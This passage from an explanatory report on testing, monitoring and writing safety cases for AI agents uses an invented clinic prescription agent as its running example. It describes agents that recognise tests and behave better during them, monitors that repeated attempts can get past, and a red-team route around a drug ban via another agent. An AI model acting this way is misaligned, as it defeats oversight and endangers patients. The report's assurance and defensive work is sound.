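The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, but the failures are much rarer. Fortune (2016) reported 32,028 deaths on US roads in 2013. People in the US drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate is roughly 1.07 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would have to drive about 280 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, estimated that this would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night.

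In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock estimated that demonstrating the safety of self-driving cars would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of test miles, depending on the claim. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million. Even 10 million miles without a death would have shown little, since a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would achieve that about 90% of the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Kalra calculated that a fleet of 10,000 cars could drive hundreds of millions of miles in six weeks, but this would put 10,000 unproven cars on public roads.

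Developers have since had to combine mileage with other evidence. According to GlobalSpec, the alternatives RAND suggested include simulators, mathematical modelling, scenario tests and pilot studies. The search for unsafe scenarios in ISO 21448 is part of the same approach. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objects that RAND's calculation is based only on the miles a car has driven. Nobody would build a car without many precautions, so he and his colleagues ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

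In a simplified version of this reasoning for the clinic, the answer depends strongly on the earlier evidence. Suppose the agent's failure rate is either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. If earlier evidence makes the lower rate 70% likely, 300 clean runs raise that to 98%, but if it makes the lower rate only 10% likely, the same runs raise it to 69%. The example makes the agent look more reliable than it should because it leaves out the rates in between. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so the clean record barely distinguishes it from a much better one.

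### Runs that resemble one another

All these figures assume independent runs. The clinic's 300 runs might consist of 30 scenarios repeated ten times each, and the repeats share a patient, a drug and a set of instructions. If the agent handles a scenario correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the later runs add less information. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters with an effective sample size:

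$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of runs per scenario, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same scenario. $\rho$ is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always agree.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Effective runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The correction is approximate here because statisticians derived it for averages, not for records with no failures. The clinic also can't estimate $\rho$ from three hundred identical outcomes, because they contain no variation. It could estimate $\rho$ from earlier versions that did fail, or assume the worst case, $\rho = 1$, and count scenarios instead of runs.

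With the same budget, 300 different scenarios run once each would support a much stronger claim about failures, but they couldn't show how consistent the agent is on any one scenario. Different scenarios may also still be related. For example, if one language model wrote all 300 from a single template, they could all omit the same kind of patient.

### Tests that shaped the agent

A team that keeps testing new versions will eventually get a clean record by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the team tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 63%. The record is even less reliable if the engineers also read the failed runs and adjust the prompt until those cases pass, since the agent then performs better on the test cases than on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,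 Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies in nine countries and the EU, warns in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) of such overfitting when evaluators tune a model to bring out its best performance. It recommends documenting each change and its effect on the results.

The clinic can keep a sealed set of cases that no engineer sees, and use it once for the final version. A public test may also have been in the model's training data. To detect this, NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks recommends canary strings, according to the cybersecurity site DCOD. These are unique sequences of characters in the test files, and a model that can reproduce one was probably trained on the test. In July 2026, NIST began offering evaluations on data it withholds from developers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first phase has few datasets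 and tasks, and that NIST cautions against reading too much into early results. Withholding the data prevents models from memorising the test, but the clinic would still need secret cases about its own patients.

### Agents that recognise a test

Sampling also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. A language model might behave differently in a test even if nobody programmed it to. Simulated customers give it cues that it is being tested, such as the unusual politeness that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found.

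Suppose the agent recognises a share $d$ of test runs and never fails in those, but fails with probability $p$ whenever it takes a run to be real. The testers will then observe a failure rate of

$$p_{\text{test}} = (1-d)\,p$$

If the agent recognises 90% of tests and behaves well on those, a 5% failure rate in use produces a failure rate of only 0.5% in the laboratory, and 300 runs will be clean 22% of the time. To correct for this, the testers would have to divide their 1% bound by $1-d$, the share of tests the agent doesn't recognise, which gives 10%. But they don't know $d$, and they can't learn it by running the same tests more often. If the agent recognised every test, even a million clean runs wouldn't show the clinic how it treats real patients.

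The clinic can look for the problem by comparing failure rates in simulated runs and a shadow deployment. A higher rate on the real requests would be a warning, though a different mix of patients could also cause it. Testers can also search the recorded reasoning for remarks that a case looks artificial, but finding none proves little, because the record may leave out things that influenced the model.

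### Failures of unequal severity

A success rate counts a badly formatted message and a dangerous prescription as one failure each. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, include severity with a formula from classical risk analysis:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

A language model looks for broken constraints in each run and grades each violation's severity as low (0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). This is better than a plain count, but averaging can still hide rare, serious violations. An agent with one low-severity violation in 4% of runs and an agent with one high-severity violation in 1% of runs both score 0.99. Because of this risk, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and recommend treating it as a hard constraint.

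The clinic could instead set a separate limit for each grade. To show a rate below 5% for minor errors, it needs 59 clean runs. It needs 299 for serious errors at 1% and about 30,000 for injuries at 1 in 10,000. For the most severe failures, counting runs becomes impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that directly would take 3 billion clean hours, or more than 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aircraft makers therefore rely largely on redundancy and on evidence about how they designed the system. The clinic can do something similar on a smaller scale with tool permissions. If the ordering system rejects every controlled drug, a few classical tests of that rule are stronger evidence than thousands of runs in which the agent happened not to order one.

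### Reliability in current agents

Rabanser and colleagues also measured how reliability has changed. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They had dropped the other 24 because their answer keys or specifications contained errors. Each model attempted every task five times, with its randomness setting at zero where the provider allowed this. They then reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents how confident they were.

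Their twelve metrics cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. To measure consistency of outcome, they compute each task's success rate $p$ over the repeated runs, score the task with a formula equivalent to $1 - 4p(1-p)$, and average the scores. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Version A of the clinic's agent would score 1, and version B would score about 0.64 given many runs per task.

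Over those two years accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Most coped well with broken tools, but many remained sensitive to harmless rewording of the request. Their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA they became no better at telling which tasks they had failed. This matters to the clinic because its agent has to recognise doubtful cases to hand them over.

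These results call for some caution because they come from only two benchmarks, with one harness each. With only 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% can have a standard error of about 8 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone. The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Reliability is also not fully independent of capability. An agent that averages 99% can't score below 0.96 on outcome consistency, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary much. For agents well below that level, a higher average doesn't guarantee steadier behaviour, so a shop or clinic has to measure both.

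### What NIST asks of automated evaluations

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models and agents. Comments closed on 31 March. The International Network's guide still cited the draft in July, and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version.

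In the draft, NIST asks evaluators to define what they want to measure, choose benchmarks that fit, record the settings, analyse the uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also encourages them to report results for individual test items and release transcripts. NIST distinguishes between variation in a score that comes from the model's randomness and variation that comes from the choice of test items. More runs per item reduce only the first, so the clinic can't reduce the uncertainty from its choice of 30 scenarios by repeating them. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST applied a statistical method called a generalised linear mixed model to results from 22 language models, and found that in many cases this method measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

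Rabanser and his Princeton colleagues objected in their comment that the draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want the basic requirements to include repeated runs, tests with reworded instructions and injected faults, and reports on the worst outcomes. Their case is strong for agents that act without approval. But an agent that is right 90% of the time may already be useful if a physician checks every renewal, and they themselves recommend stricter requirements for agents with more autonomy.

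### The numbers each domain must supply

The formulas for pass^k, the zero-failure bound and clustering hold in every domain because they depend only on how the runs were drawn. Before using them, domain experts have to decide what counts as one exposure, which failures matter, how often each may occur and which cases are too similar to count separately. They also have to choose $k$ and the confidence level. Moving from 95% to 99% confidence raises the required number of failure-free runs by about half.

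| | Refunds in the shop (invented) | Renewals at the clinic (invented) | Driving (US figures for 2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of exposure | One request | One renewal | One mile |
| Failure | A refund the shop doesn't owe | An injury to a patient | A death |
| Tolerable rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.07 in 100 million |
| Clean record needed at 95% confidence | 299 requests | About 30,000 renewals | About 280 million miles |
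| Likely source of clustering | Same product or policy clause | Same drug or illness | Same roads, weather or software |

The shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month, so it could collect the 299 runs it needs in a day. The clinic handles only 300 renewals a month and would need more than eight years of shadow deployment to collect enough. It will have to rely on simulated cases for most of its evidence, or keep requiring a physician's approval and make a weaker claim about the agent alone.

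## Monitoring in operation and revalidating after a change

Collecting 30,000 clean renewals would take the clinic more than eight years, and the provider would almost certainly have retired the model by then. To keep relying on its test results, the clinic has to limit the harm a bad action can do, notice when the agent's behaviour shifts, and know which tests to repeat after a change.

### An untrusted component with a simpler backup

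In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled the nose up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the case to introduce runtime assurance, in which engineers let a component they can't fully verify control a system and add a simpler mechanism that overrides it when necessary.

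In the version known as the Simplex architecture, control switches completely from the untrusted component to a verified fallback. According to *S3A* (2012), engineers have used it in pacemakers and avionics. The clinic could assign the same roles to its own software and staff:

| Role | F-16 | Clinic (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted component | The pilot | The agent |
| Monitor | Software that compares the path of a recovery manoeuvre with a terrain map | A program that compares each proposed order with the patient's record, the list of renewable drugs and the interaction database's answer |
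| Fallback | Level the wings and pull up | Hold the order and refer the patient to a physician |
| Switching rule | Take over when the recovery path would meet the terrain plus a buffer; hand back once the aircraft will clear it | Hold any order that fails a check; only a physician can release it |

The fallback can be much simpler than the component it replaces because, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out, the two don't have to provide equivalent functions. For example, a fallback can pull an aircraft up without completing the pilot's mission, or hold an order without renewing the prescription.

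The switch has to happen while the fallback can still work. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. If a car travels at speed $v$ and can brake at a rate $a$, it can stop before a wall at distance $d$ only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

At 20 metres per second, braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that checks ten times a second has to brake at 27 metres, because the car covers two metres between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this margin as a common way to set the switching rule. The clinic can calculate a similar margin. If the agent holds every order for two hours and a physician may take 90 minutes to respond, the monitor has to flag a doubtful order within the first 30 minutes.

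### Actions that a stop cannot undo

A software agent may have no safe state comparable to an aircraft circling at a safe height, because many of its actions take effect in a single step. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which deals with agents that change cloud infrastructure, therefore places its check before a proposed change reaches the system that carries it out. At the clinic, stopping the agent after a patient has collected a harmful drug prevents further orders but doesn't recover the drug.

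Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. Suppose the pharmacy requires the agent to cancel an old order before it places a new one. A monitor that halts the agent between the two steps leaves the patient with no order. The monitor should check both steps before the agent takes the first, and the clinic should have a way to restore the cancelled order.

A fallback can restrict the agent without shutting it down. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of an industrial agent that investigates machine faults and may take only reversible actions within set limits. When a check fails or uncertainty is high, a supervisor program restricts the agent to monitoring or to reducing a machine's load, or refers the case to a person. The clinic's agent could similarly keep collecting patients' answers while a physician takes over the orders.

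Developers have built monitors for language-model agents. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes AgentSpec, which enforces constraints that users write in a special-purpose language, and ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents and checks the agent's actions against them. But *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting designs such as Simplex to these agents an open question, because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored procedures more than from broken hardware or explicit errors in logic.

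### Two limits on what a monitor can guarantee

Engineers like runtime assurance partly because they can replace the untrusted component without verifying the monitor again. In the mathematical draft *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) work out when this is justified. The component must be unable to bypass the monitor, the fallback must be sound, and every action the monitor would admit must be safe.

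A monitor that judges each proposal separately can fail the last condition. Suppose it wrongly admits 5% of unsafe orders and the agent tries again after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ unsafe orders gets through is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k$$

The chance that the monitor wrongly approves at least one attempt is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for 50, even if the agent isn't trying to evade the monitor. A fixed rule that always gives the same answer to the same order is less vulnerable to repeated attempts than a language model acting as a judge. The clinic can also use a latched fallback, which stays in control until someone meets a release condition. After the first rejection, the case would go to a physician and the agent could not try again.

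The other limit comes from missing information. Suppose two patients have identical records and send identical messages, but one has a rash she hasn't mentioned. If $\alpha$ is the probability that the monitor admits the harmful renewal and $\beta$ the probability that it blocks the harmless one, Wan and colleagues show that

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1$$

A monitor that allows the harmful renewal at most 1% of the time must block the harmless one at least 99% of the time. Asking the patient about side effects can solve this if the patient answers accurately, but better software can't.

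### Detecting drift

A monitor that checks individual orders can miss drift, a change in the agent's inputs or behaviour that becomes visible only over many cases. The clinic can track the agent's inputs, such as the share of patients taking five or more drugs. Changes there show up quickly but may be harmless. The clinic can also check whether a tool is returning more errors or older data. Some failures are normal. In the experiments in *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), 35 of 7,524 calls to model providers failed, or about 0.5%. Outcomes such as side effects matter most, but they may take weeks to appear and patients may not report them.

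Physicians' overrides are often the most convenient signal. Suppose physicians still approve every renewal and normally reject 5% of the agent's recommendations. After an unannounced change to the model, they reject 10%. The clinic counts rejections in successive groups of 100 renewals, which take ten days each, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a threshold $c$. If $q$ is the probability that a group reaches the threshold, an alarm takes $1/q$ groups on average:

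$$q = P(X \ge c), \qquad X \sim \text{Binomial}(100, p)$$

With a threshold of ten, $q$ is 2.8% at the normal rejection rate and 55% after the change. A false alarm then occurs about once every 35 groups, and detecting the change takes 1.8 groups on average.

| Rejections that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect the change | Additional bad recommendations by then |
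|---|---|---|---|
| 8 in 100 | 2.6 months | 13 days | 6 |
| 10 in 100 | 12 months | 18 days | 9 |
| 12 in 100 | 6.5 years | 34 days | 17 |

While physicians approve every renewal, they can catch the additional bad recommendations, so the clinic could accept the slowest setting. Without that approval, the clinic would depend more on the drift check, but it might have physicians audit only one renewal in ten. Collecting a group of 100 audited renewals would then take 100 days, and even the middle threshold would need about six months to detect the change. By then, the agent would have sent about 90 additional bad orders.

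The shop could use the same formula, but it should choose its own threshold. With 10,000 requests a month and a program that judges every refund, the slowest setting would detect the change in about a day, but it would also raise a false alarm every ten weeks. Watching more signals also increases the number of false alarms. Four independent signals that each raise one false alarm a year would together raise one about every three months.

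False alarms can make people abandon a monitor. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. The designers also had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and concluded that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not count as a nuisance. The clinic could similarly ask physicians to mark the step in recorded trajectories at which they would have stopped the agent.

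An alarm doesn't identify the cause. To narrow it down, the clinic can run the same simulated cases every night. If the results on these cases stay the same while rejections rise, the patients or the physicians have probably changed. If the results worsen as rejections rise, the agent or one of its tools is the more likely cause. A fall in rejections is also ambiguous, because tired physicians may be approving more bad recommendations. The clinic can check for this by running a new trial with planted errors.

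There is little public field data on how well such monitoring works for agents. The Utah pilot is a useful exception because physicians reviewed the agent's recommendations, but the figures reported for its first five months are totals, which don't indicate whether agreement rose or fell or how quickly anyone would have noticed a decline. Research is of limited help, since only 14 of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped deal mainly with validity over time.

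### Change control step by step

Whether a drift alarm or a planned improvement prompts a change, the clinic can follow the same procedure:

1. Record the current versions of the model, harness, instructions, tools and policy, so that staff can restore them.
2. Describe the proposed change and the reason for it.
3. List the test results that depend on the part being changed.
4. Choose the new tests and the required results before running any of them.
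5. Run the old and new versions on the same cases, then run the new version on sealed cases.
6. Have someone outside the development team approve or reject the change.
7. Release it to a few patients first, under closer monitoring, and restore the old version if a stated limit is crossed.
8. Update the records, tell the physicians what has changed, and set new baselines for drift detection.

The third step works only if the clinic has recorded the assumptions behind each result. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes tracking these assumptions so that a change invalidates the evidence that depends on them. It also proposes measuring invalidation latency, the delay between a change and the withdrawal of the affected evidence. If the interaction database changes on 1 March and the clinic withdraws the results that depend on it on 20 March, the clinic has relied on expired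 evidence for 19 days.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Manufacturers of medical devices can have some of these decisions reviewed in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how a manufacturer can submit planned changes to an AI-enabled device together with the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The current version of the guidance, issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts for the plan.

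The first part, the description of modifications, lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often the manufacturer expects to make them, whether people or software will implement them, and whether every device will receive the same version. The second part, the modification protocol, covers the data, retraining, tests, acceptance criteria and update procedure for each change. It can list drift as a trigger for retraining. The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

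In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, software raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original. A retrained model that meets both criteria can go into use. In another scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new application to claim this, because the plan included no tests of prediction. A new application is also needed when a manufacturer makes a listed change but doesn't follow the plan's protocol, as when a manufacturer of ventilator software tests the change against a different reference standard.

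FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the most recent version. If the clinic compared only successive versions and accepted a loss of one percentage point each time, ten updates could lower its agent's success rate from 95% to 85% while passing every comparison. A manufacturer that can't resolve a failed test has to record the failure and leave the change out.

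### Surveillance in the EU and updates by a provider

A change control plan covers changes that a manufacturer can foresee. Post-market surveillance tracks devices in use, so it can reveal problems that nobody planned for. Mirto and colleagues note that the EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires this surveillance, but the guidance on how it applies is not binding. Surveillance can show that a device needs changing, but it doesn't authorise the change in advance. The two approaches complement each other, and the FDA expects manufacturers to monitor devices they modify under a plan. The FDA's recommendations are not binding either, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can face legal action.

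Both approaches place duties on a manufacturer that controls its product. The clinic rents its model from an outside provider, which may change it for reasons unrelated to prescriptions. The clinic can't write a retraining protocol for a model it doesn't train, but it can request a fixed version and a contractual notice period, test the replacement while the old version is still available, and run its nightly cases to detect unannounced changes. Even under a fixed version name, the provider could still change a safety filter or the way it stores long conversations. If the provider retires the old version before the clinic has finished testing, the clinic can have physicians handle the renewals.

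### Which evidence expires

The table applies these ideas to four changes at the clinic, assuming that everything else stays the same.

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Success rates, pass^k and failure bounds; results of shadow deployment; drift baselines | Tests of limits enforced outside the model; tests of the harness on prepared outputs; scenarios and their expected results |
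| Changed tool interface | Contract and fault-injection tests of that tool; trajectories that use it; tests of monitor rules that read its output | Tests of other tools; trajectories that don't use the tool, after a spot check |
| Changed policy text | Expected results for affected cases; grades based on the old rule; measured compliance with that rule | Tool tests; tests of permissions that the new policy leaves alone; results on unrelated rules, after a spot check |
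| New patient group | Overall success rates and drift baselines for the clinic as a whole | Results for the earlier patients; tests of tools and permissions |

A new model version invalidates the most evidence, because the agent may now choose different actions in every scenario. The ban on controlled drugs still holds if the ordering system enforces it and the agent has no other way to order. The evidence for a language-model judge is less secure. Physicians may have found the judge reliable on the old agent's messages, but the new agent might make errors that those messages didn't contain, so physicians should grade a fresh sample. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the component it monitors.

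A small change in an interface can make previously harmless behaviour a fault. *Callability Is Not Operability* tests agents with interfaces that differ in whether they recognise duplicate requests and let the agent verify what happened. Suppose the pharmacy accepts an order but its reply gets lost, so the agent sends the order again. If the old interface recognised the duplicate but the new one doesn't, the patient now receives the drug twice, although the agent behaved the same way. Trajectories that never use the changed tool also need a spot check, because the agent reads every tool's description when deciding what to do.

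Policy text needs similar care because it is both a rule for the clinic and an instruction to the model. If the clinic lowers the maximum renewal from 90 days to 60, its testers have to update the expected results before running any tests, or the oracle will reject correct orders. They should also repeat some cases on other rules, since new wording in one paragraph can affect how a model follows the next. If the ordering system enforces the 90-day limit, the clinic has to change and test that permission too.

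When the clinic admits a new patient group, such as people under 18, the agent stays the same, so its results for adults still hold. But they are weak evidence of how it will perform for children, whose doses may depend on body weight. The clinic needs new scenarios, simulated patients and expected results for children, and should track the rejection rate for their recommendations separately. If children made up 10% of renewals and physicians rejected 20% of the recommendations for them, the overall rate would rise only from 5% to 6.5%, too little for the drift check to detect quickly. Similarly, FDA allows a change control plan to cover better performance for a subgroup within the population a device was already meant for, but requires a new application for a population outside the intended use.

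## Assurance cases and independent review

An assurance case records which claim each result supports, and why. The clinic needs this record to know which results to withdraw after a change. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

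### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot order a controlled drug". The context defines the claim's terms and where the claim holds, including the agent's operating conditions. Evidence consists of facts such as test results and records. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence, or a set of narrower claims, supports the main claim. An assumption is a statement that the author relies on without supporting it. Engineers call a reason to doubt any of these parts a defeater.

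Authors can easily forget to include the argument that links the evidence to the claim, because the evidence seems sufficient on its own. For example, 300 runs without failures on simulated patients support a claim about real patients only if the authors explain why the two groups behave alike.

Engineers often draw the case as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Yu and colleagues describe as the most used graphical notation. Claims, called "goals", appear in rectangles. A "strategy", in a parallelogram, explains how narrower goals add up to a broader one. A "solution", in a circle, refers to a piece of evidence. Arrows with solid heads lead from a goal to its support, and those with hollow heads lead to its context and assumptions. A hollow diamond marks a goal that the author hasn't yet developed.

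Real assurance cases are much larger than textbook diagrams. One for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) report in *I came, I saw, I certified* that companies often write these cases in ordinary prose. Prose is easier to produce, but its ambiguities and cross-references make the argument harder to follow.

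### A case for the prescription agent

Suppose the clinic wants to stop having physicians approve every renewal. It writes this small case:

| Element | Content (invented) |
|---|---|
| Main goal | The agent places a harmful order in fewer than 1% of renewal requests |
| Context | Adults; listed drugs; fixed versions of the model, harness and policy. "Harmful" means that a physician who knew all the facts would have refused the order as unsafe |
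| Strategy | Treat unlisted drugs and listed drugs separately |
| Goal for unlisted drugs | The agent cannot obtain them |
| Solution | Tests in which the ordering system rejected every unlisted drug |
| Goal for listed drugs | The agent orders one that is unsafe for the patient in fewer than 1% of requests |
| Solution | 300 different simulated cases in which a language-model judge found no harmful order |
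| Assumption | Simulated patients reveal their symptoms as real patients do |

Under the GSN standard, reviewers follow four steps. They work out how the argument fits together, check its form for problems such as circular reasoning or unsupported goals, check that the author has explained enough, and look for defeaters. The clinic's case has few problems of form but several defeaters.

A tester persuades the clinic's agent to ask the pharmacy's stock agent for a controlled drug, and the pharmacy's agent adds it to the delivery. This is a rebutting defeater, because it shows that the goal for unlisted drugs is false. The tests of the ordering system were correct but covered only one route. To repair the case, the clinic gets the pharmacy to reject any drug request that doesn't come through the ordering system, repeats the attack and adds the result as evidence.

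A physician then reads the transcripts and notices that the simulated patients mention every symptom in their first message. This finding is an undercutting defeater. The agent may still be safe, but the 300 runs no longer support the claim, because the agent never had to ask about symptoms. The clinic rebuilds its simulated patients from transcripts of real renewals, so that some mention a rash only when the agent asks about side effects.

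The judge is another weak point. When physicians give it a set of harmful orders, it catches only 80% of them. If it misses orders at random, an agent that places harmful orders in 1% of cases will appear to do so in only 0.8%. The number of clean runs $n$ must therefore satisfy

$$(1 - 0.8 \times 0.01)^n \le 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n \ge 373$$

The clinic can run at least 373 of the new cases, or have physicians grade 300 of them.

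The strategy also has a gap, because neither goal covers a safe order that the agent repeats after the pharmacy's reply gets lost. The clinic adds a goal for duplicate orders and supports it with a test in which an engineer drops the reply.

Even after these repairs, the agent may recognise simulated cases and behave better in them. The clinic can't rule this out, so it records it as a residual risk. A named physician then has to decide whether to accept the risk, perhaps on condition that colleagues audit one renewal in ten.

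### From nuclear plants to frontier AI

Assurance cases formally entered the UK nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They suit regulators who set goals and leave operators to argue how their own plant meets them. UK regulations of 1992 required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations, and by 2014 about three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The driving standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600 endorse the method. In medicine, the FDA has promoted it, and researchers have published a safety case for a patient-controlled pain relief pump.

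Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, took up the idea around 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

A system with a safety case can still be unsafe. *CoDefeater* (2024) links a major aviation accident to flawed reasoning in the safety case for a low-altitude warning system. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm what their authors already believed. They take the term from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

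### AMLAS, a template for learned components

Most of these traditions assume that engineers specify what a component does. The University of York developed AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, for components that learn their behaviour from data. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offer it for fields including health care, cars and manufacturing. It has six stages:

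1. Engineers define the component's role and the safety requirements it must meet.
2. They translate these into requirements for the model, such as how many pedestrians it may miss.
3. They specify data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete.
4. They train the model, record their design choices and test it.
5. Verifiers check the model against the requirements.
6. Engineers integrate it into the system, test realistic scenarios and log its errors.

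At each stage the team fills in an argument pattern, a piece of a safety case with blanks for the system's details. If the model fails a requirement, the team returns to an earlier stage. The patterns can be used in many domains because they leave the hazards, requirements and data open. AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so someone has to justify those elsewhere in the case.

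*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process, which produces 34 items of safety evidence, to a component that brakes in an emergency to avoid pedestrians. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, had to extend the process for software that learns by trial and error from a reward. Such software generates its own data as it acts, so they replaced the fixed datasets with a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers never see. They also added the reward function to the design record and sequences of actions to the error log, because a bad outcome may have begun several steps earlier.

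They demonstrated this with a simulated delivery vehicle that had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. It passed the developers' 1,000 trials, with 60.2% of missions successful and an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. The verifiers then ran 250 trials in which it started close to an obstacle. Success fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the verifiers advised returning to the third stage.

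The hidden plan exposed a weakness that the developers' tests had missed, but the evidence for the vehicle's earlier pass was also weaker than it looked. With 1,000 trials, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true success rate could have been 57%. The requirement on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the tests measured an average, and many missions could have exceeded 20 steps even though the average was 15.94. A reviewer looking for defeaters could have found both problems without running the vehicle again.

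Imrie and colleagues also mention a team that applied three of the stages to a small robotic car after building it. All three examples involve vehicles, so they are weak evidence that the template works in a clinic. Sivakumar and colleagues raise a similar concern that researchers sometimes test argument patterns only on simplified examples, such as a partial assurance case for an airbag controller.

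The clinic would have particular trouble with the third and fourth stages, because it rents its model and has neither the training data nor the design record. The provider could fill the gap with a safety case for the model as a component. But *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier developers don't currently make such cases available, so the clinic has to rely more heavily on its own tests and on limits outside the model.

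### The dispute over frontier AI safety cases

Frontier developers do have the training data and design records, but critics say they make too little use of them. Feakins and colleagues at York argue that the literature on frontier AI relies on the authority of safety cases while leaving out much of the practice. They say researchers mostly try to show that a finished model doesn't do dangerous things. Aerospace engineers test finished engines too, but they also argue from the design decisions that made failure less likely. Feakins and colleagues want frontier developers to start a safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model.

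They also criticise how the literature chooses hazards. One influential framework covers only catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A badly specified goal could cause smaller harms long before that, and it is unclear at what point it would count as a hazard. Conventional practice is to list the hazard first, then estimate its probability and severity, reduce the risk and record who accepts the remainder. The critics also find structural faults, including a claim about cyberattacks that is linked to evidence without an argument.

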